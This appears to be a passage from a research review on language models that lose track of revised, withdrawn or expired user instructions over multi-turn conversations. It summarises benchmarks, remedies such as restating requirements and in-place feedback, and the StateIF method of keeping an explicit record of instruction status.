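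*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and harder conversations. The simulated user revealed new details twice, changed a detail twice and switched to a related task twice. The last message always completed the instructions for a task from an existing benchmark, so the benchmark's automatic check could score the answer. The table shows accuracy with a single complete message, then with the changing conversation.

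| Model | School maths | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0% → 80.5% | 80% → 71% | 65% → 57% | 86% → 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% → 82.0% | 75% → 72% | 51% → 40% | 86% → 84% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5% → 79.5% | 75% → 68% | 55% → 52% | 86% → 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5% → 78.5% | 76% → 53% | 36% → 15% | 76% → 76% |

For GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the relative drop averages 11% to 12% over the four tasks. That is far below 39%, but the tasks differ, so comparing the two figures gives only a rough measure of progress. The school maths problems show most clearly that the difficulty persists, because these models solve nearly all of them when given the whole problem at once. Three other models scored zero on software repair, and at least one of them, GPT 5.1, repeatedly ran out of its allotted tool calls.

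Training can recover much of the performance that models lose when details merely arrive late. In *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026), small models learned to answer a request spread over several messages as they would if it came in one. They recovered 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces IntentFlux, a benchmark that includes two kinds of outdated requests in each conversation. In the first kind, the user later replaces a value, such as the programming language. In the second, the user later withdraws a constraint, which the benchmark keeps only if obeying it would change the grade. In conversations with the largest number of outdated requests, the eight models tested completely solved 18% to 26% of 125 tasks, compared with 58% to 64% when one message gave the final task. Claude Opus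 4.7 fell from 59.2% to 18.4%, and GPT-5.4 from 60.8% to 22.4%.

Conversation length alone doesn't explain the lower scores. In a control with just as many turns, the user gave the whole task in the first message and then only confirmed that nothing had changed. The average score was 0.734, close to the 0.778 for a single message, while the matching conversations with revisions scored 0.469. However, the control also kept all the requirements in one place, so part of the remaining gap may come from scattered requirements, as in the experiment by Laban and colleagues, rather than outdated ones.

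The agents' errors support the same conclusion. Zhang, Cao and colleagues observed that agents often correctly dropped a goal the user had deleted. In function-calling tasks, a common error was putting a replacement value in the wrong place.

### The model's own earlier replies

Even if the user's messages are clear, the model's earlier replies can cause it to keep parts of its answer to an old request. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a real conversation in which a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for drawing complex data in two dimensions, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", naming an alternative method. The model switched methods but kept a distance measure from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. With the earlier reply removed from its input, the model wrote correct code. The user had never asked for that distance measure,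 so a list of the user's requests wouldn't have shown that it was out of date.

Huang and colleagues found that replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often preserved the quality of later answers while using about an eighth of the text. One reason is that 36.4% of the follow-up messages they studied made sense on their own.

Another option is to let the user correct the reply itself. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, describe three ways in which a model can mishandle a correction sent as a message:

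- it damages something that was already right;
- it ignores the correction and repeats the mistake;
- it makes the correction but introduces new errors in the steps that follow.

With in-place feedback, the user edits the faulty passage and deletes the text that depends on it, and the model continues from there. The experiment also included a halfway version, which sent the edited reply as a new message and kept the whole history. These are the percentages of problems solved by the tenth reply:

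| Problems and model | First reply | Ordinary feedback | Edited reply sent as a message | In-place feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| Maths, Gemma-3-4B | 49.2 | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| Science, Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| Science, Gemma-3-4B | 5.6 | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |

On the science questions, most of the gain came from putting the correction in the right place, even with the old conversation still there. For Qwen on maths, all of the gain came from continuing directly from the corrected text.

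In a separate test with logic puzzles, models given ordinary feedback kept more than 90% of the entries that were already right. Their main failures were in accepting corrections and fixing errors that nobody had pointed out, and they did less of both as the conversation grew. Models given in-place feedback did better at both in later turns.

A language model made the edits in these experiments, and a check found only 40.6% of its edits on the maths problems appropriate, so people who edit carefully might gain more from editing. In a small study, 15 researchers used both editing and messaging to refine summaries of papers they knew. They rated editing above messaging on all five questions, including one on fatigue, and gave their highest ratings to mixing the two freely.

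If a user edits a document to delete a risk note, there is no instruction to withdraw later. But the model also has no instruction to follow when it writes the next document, which may well contain a risk note again.

A reply can also follow the new request and still mention the old one. *AFVE-Bench* (Chu, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a login guide rewritten around a new method. The guide describes the new method correctly but opens with "Unlike the earlier persistent-login approach", although its readers never saw the earlier version. Two annotators judged replies from 11 model configurations in English and Chinese. Of 2,388 replies that fully adopted the new approach after the user had dropped an old one, 472 (19.8%) still revealed the old one, usually by contrasting it with the new one.

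The comparison conditions cast doubt on whether the abandoned request caused this. The background material mentioned the old approach in every conversation, and the rate was 19.3% when the user never asked for that approach, 20.5% after one earlier request and 19.0% after two. Models seem prone to contrast an answer with any alternative they have read about, whether or not the user ever asked for it.

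### Gathering the instructions in one place

If scattered and outdated messages cause trouble, software could restate the requirements before the model answers. Laban and colleagues tried this by adding a last message that repeated everything the user had said. GPT-4o's average rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, still short of the 93.0% it reached with the original instruction. Real software wouldn't know which message was the last, but it could repeat everything at each turn, which gave 65.3%. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that having a separate component rewrite vague messages as explicit instructions significantly reduced the loss in performance.

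Rewriting also helped web agents, which are models that operate a browser. In *DYNAREV*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave five models 181 tasks in which the user's goal changed partway through. A user might ask for a daytime flight from New York to Los Angeles and then, once the agent had seen the search results, add that it must be nonstop. Other users replaced a requirement, either outright or only if a condition held that the agent had to check. For example, a user might accept an overnight flight if daytime flights cost over $150 more.

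The best model on average, Gemini-3.8-Flash, met 73.5% of the requirements. No model completed more than 43.1% of the tasks in full. Right after a change, the agents adjusted their behaviour appropriately about two-thirds of the time, but when they did, they still met only 59% to 72% of the requirements in that change.

The low scores may not be due to changing goals, because these tasks are hard even when the goals stay the same. On 30 tasks where requirements were only added, results were better in 32% of comparisons and worse in 28% when the requirements were revealed gradually. The researchers didn't make this comparison for replaced requirements, and none of the tasks withdrew a requirement without replacing it.

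Their test of remedies, which used one model, is more informative. Replacing the accumulated messages with a single rewritten instruction raised the share of requirements met from 64.7% to 71.8% and reduced the number of steps from 50 to 45. Restarting the browser after each change lowered the share to 58.6%, because the agent had to redo work it could have kept.

The rewriting has to leave out instructions that no longer apply. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models pairs of conflicting instructions, neither of which mentioned the other, and recorded which one each reply followed. When both instructions were in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one, depending on the model. When the instructions were in separate messages, that share was only 23% to 63%. So a summary that copies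 "use a table" and then "write a paragraph" into one message could lead a model to follow the older request.

Simple compression made little difference in tests by Zhang, Cao and colleagues. Two existing tools that summarise long conversations scored 0.354 and 0.392, compared with 0.367 for the untouched conversation. This may be because a summary can accurately report an earlier and a later request without showing which one is in force.

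### A record of what is in force

StateIF, which Yang (2026) presents in *When Instructions Change*, trains a model to write down the status of every instruction before it answers. Each entry in this record, the instruction state, has eight fields:

- an identifier;
- the content;
- the source (system, user or assistant);
- the turn in which the instruction first appeared;
- its scope, which can be the whole session, this turn, the next few turns, or whenever some condition holds;
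- its current status;
- the instruction that last changed that status;
- the condition that triggers it, if there is one.

An instruction has one of six statuses. It can be active, superseded by another instruction, revoked, expired, dormant until its condition holds, or in conflict with an instruction from a higher-ranked source. Seven actions move instructions between them:

| Action | Example | Effect |
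|---|---|---|
| Add | "Present results as a table" | The new instruction becomes active |
| Override | "Reply in English from now on" | The old instruction is superseded and the new one active |
| Revoke | "Stop adding risk notes" | The old instruction is revoked for good |
| Except | "Skip the table this once" | The old instruction is superseded until the exception expires, then active again |
| Conditional | "If I paste code, explain it" | The new instruction is dormant, and active only while the condition holds |
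| Reaffirm | "Yes, still in English" | Nothing changes |
| Expire | The last of "the next three replies" | The instruction is expired |

Yang illustrates the method with a conversation of six turns. The system message forbids quoting internal prices. The user first asks for replies in Chinese and results in a table, and in the second turn for a risk note whenever a price comes up. The third turn switches the language to English. In the fourth, the user wants a paragraph in place of the table, just this once. The fifth withdraws the risk note, and the sixth asks for the internal prices. If every reply involves some price, so that the condition on the risk note always holds, the record develops like this:

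| Instruction | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never quote internal prices | active | active | active | active | active | active |
| Reply in Chinese | active | active | superseded | superseded | superseded | superseded |
| Use a table | active | active | active | superseded | active | active |
| Add a risk note | – | active | active | active | revoked | revoked |
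| Reply in English | – | – | active | active | active | active |
| Write a paragraph this once | – | – | – | active | expired | expired |
| Give the internal prices | – | – | – | – | – | conflict |

The sixth reply should therefore be in English, present its results in a table, contain no risk note and decline to give the internal prices. A model that always obeyed the latest message on each subject would write a paragraph and reveal the prices. A model that only ranked instructions by source would still add the risk note, because no other instruction conflicts with it. The order of the messages also matters, because if the user had withdrawn the risk note before asking for it, the reply should include it. The additive update from the robot methods can't represent this because it ignores order.

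The record separates omission, which is breaking an instruction that is in force, from residue, which is following one that is no longer in force. Replying in a paragraph at turn six is an error of both kinds, because it breaks the request for a table and continues an exception that has expired. A leftover risk note breaks no current instruction, so a score that checks only those instructions can't detect it.

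### Training a model to keep the record

Language models in three roles generated StateIF's training conversations. One plays the user. Before writing each message, it chooses one of 12 kinds of change or conflict to introduce. In 40% of turns it picks one of two harmless kinds, so that the model being trained also learns to recognize when nothing has changed. It often makes its messages harder to interpret, for example by burying a request in a long message or using a double negative. A second model updates the record and checks for mistakes, such as a one-time exception entered as a permanent withdrawal.

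The third model writes the replies without access to the record. It receives only a plain first-person sentence about each instruction, such as a reminder that the user asked for risk notes in turn two and withdrew the request in turn five. In an earlier version that showed the status labels, 35.4% of the reasoning copied them, but a model in real use would have no such labels.

The process scores five candidate replies per turn and keeps the best one if it scores above 0.95:

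$$\text{score}=\bar s_A-0.2\cdot\frac{\text{lapsed instructions that the reply still follows}}{\text{lapsed instructions checked}}$$

Here s̄_A is the average score on the instructions in force, and lapsed instructions are those superseded, revoked or expired. At turn six of the example, three instructions are in force and three have lapsed. A reply that does everything right except for adding a risk note scores 1 − 0.2/3, or about 0.93, and fails. A reply with a paragraph instead of the table scores about 0.60. Once five or more instructions have lapsed, a reply that still follows one of them can score 0.96 and pass, unless another candidate does better. Lapsed instructions accumulate in long conversations, so the filter is most lenient in the conversations where replies are most likely to still follow one.

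Two rules prevent false alarms. First, the process ignores lapsed instructions that only asked for something to be absent, which make up 37.8% of all lapsed entries. If the user withdraws "don't use the first person", a reply without the word "I" doesn't show that the model is still following that instruction. Second, a reply that satisfies both the old instruction and its replacement counts as correct, such as a 400-word reply after "at most 800 words" replaces "at most 500 words".

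After a user withdraws "use a table", a table may still be the best format, so its presence doesn't prove that the model is obeying the old request. StateIF still penalises the table, which, in belief revision terms, trains the model to treat many withdrawals as bans. People often do mean a ban when they say "stop adding risk notes", but not when they say "you don't have to".

Training has two stages. The model first learns to copy examples in which the record comes at the start of the reasoning, before the reply. Reinforcement learning then rewards its own attempts:

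$$R=R_{\text{out}}+R_{\text{state}}+R_{\text{rep}}+R_{\text{hal}}$$

R_out scores the reply much as above, but gives more weight to instructions that the latest message changed and penalizes following revoked ones more heavily. R_state compares the model's record with the reference and rewards the model for listing the right instructions with the right status, without inventing extra ones. R_rep penalizes repetitive reasoning. R_hal penalizes claims about instructions that are unsupported by the conversation, such as a withdrawal that never happened. Yang keeps the last three terms small enough that a good record can't outweigh a bad reply.

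### How much the record helps

Yang trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 12,900 simulated turns and tested them on five public benchmarks. Training raised the average score by 6.4 points for the model with 4 billion parameters, 10.3 for the one with 8 billion and 12.7 for the one with 32 billion.

| Model size | Gain on conversations | Gain on single requests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 6.5 | 6.1 |
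| 8 billion | 11.1 | 8.7 |
| 32 billion | 14.7 | 8.6 |

The last column covers single requests, which have no history to track, so the gains there suggest that much of the improvement comes from better instruction-following in general. This could explain nearly all of the smallest model's improvement. The best evidence for the record comes from SEQUOR, a benchmark of long conversations in which users add and replace requirements. Over 30 turns, the rate at which the models met every requirement fell by 16 to 33 points before training and by about 3 points after it.

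The paper reports no ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method at a time, so training on the same conversations without the record might have achieved much of the gain. It also doesn't report how often models followed revoked instructions before and after training, although its purpose was to expose this error, called residue. On MultiChallenge, which tests memory and consistency but not withdrawn instructions, StateIF scored 50.9%. ImpRIF, a method for complex single requests, scored 57.8% when used to train the same 32-billion-parameter model.

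The simulated conversations also have limits. About 60% of their turns involve changes or conflicts, while users rarely changed their goal midway in the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. A model trained on so many changes may treat instructions as withdrawn when they still apply. The simulated user also decides what kind of change to make before writing the message, so every message has a definite meaning, but real users may not have decided whether they want the table removed for one reply or permanently.

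Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested StateForge, a system that tracks requirements without retraining the main model. A separate model lists the current requirements, and StateForge places the list just before the user's latest message. It also removes conclusions that depended on a deleted requirement, which is what the UMAP example needed. StateForge raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467, and a perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549. The model scored 0.778 when a single message gave the final task, so even a perfect list closed only 44% of the gap while the old conversation remained in view. An ordinary recap with the same computing budget did not do significantly worse than StateForge, so a structured list may not be necessary.

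### What a record can't settle

The user's words may not be enough to decide what goes into the record. "No table here, please" could apply to this reply, this document or everything from now on. StateIF requires the model to choose one scope, and if it chooses the wrong one, it will follow it consistently. The record could instead keep each plausible reading with a probability, or the model could ask the user. Current models rarely bring up such problems. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, a keyword search found that at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged about it.

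People also withdraw requests without saying so. A user who asked for a playful tone and later writes "this is going to the board" probably wants the jokes removed. A change of task is harder to interpret. Tack and colleagues assume that details shared by two tasks carry over, so if someone looks for a restaurant in Brooklyn and then asks to book a table, they still mean Brooklyn. But a request to see three options applies only to the search, while a nut allergy should still apply after any change of task. The wording of a request doesn't show whether it depends on the task, so the model has to use background knowledge about restaurants and allergies, and about how bad each mistake would be.

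The longest scope in StateIF is one session, so it doesn't cover whether a request should become a lasting preference. Repetition is weaker evidence of a lasting preference than it seems. If a user writes "in English" five times in one conversation because the model keeps slipping into Chinese, that is little evidence of what the user will want in tomorrow's conversation. Requests in five separate conversations are stronger evidence, unless all five concern the same client.

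A mistaken preference can be hard to undo once software saves it as a note for later sessions. Laddha and colleagues put a user's request and a conflicting saved note into a single message, and the models mostly followed whichever came first. Software that inserts saved notes above the user's new message could therefore cause a model to follow an old preference over a new request. Saving the circumstances along with the preference would help. A model that reads "asked for English in reports to one client" instead of "prefers English" has a reason to set the note aside when it writes for someone else.
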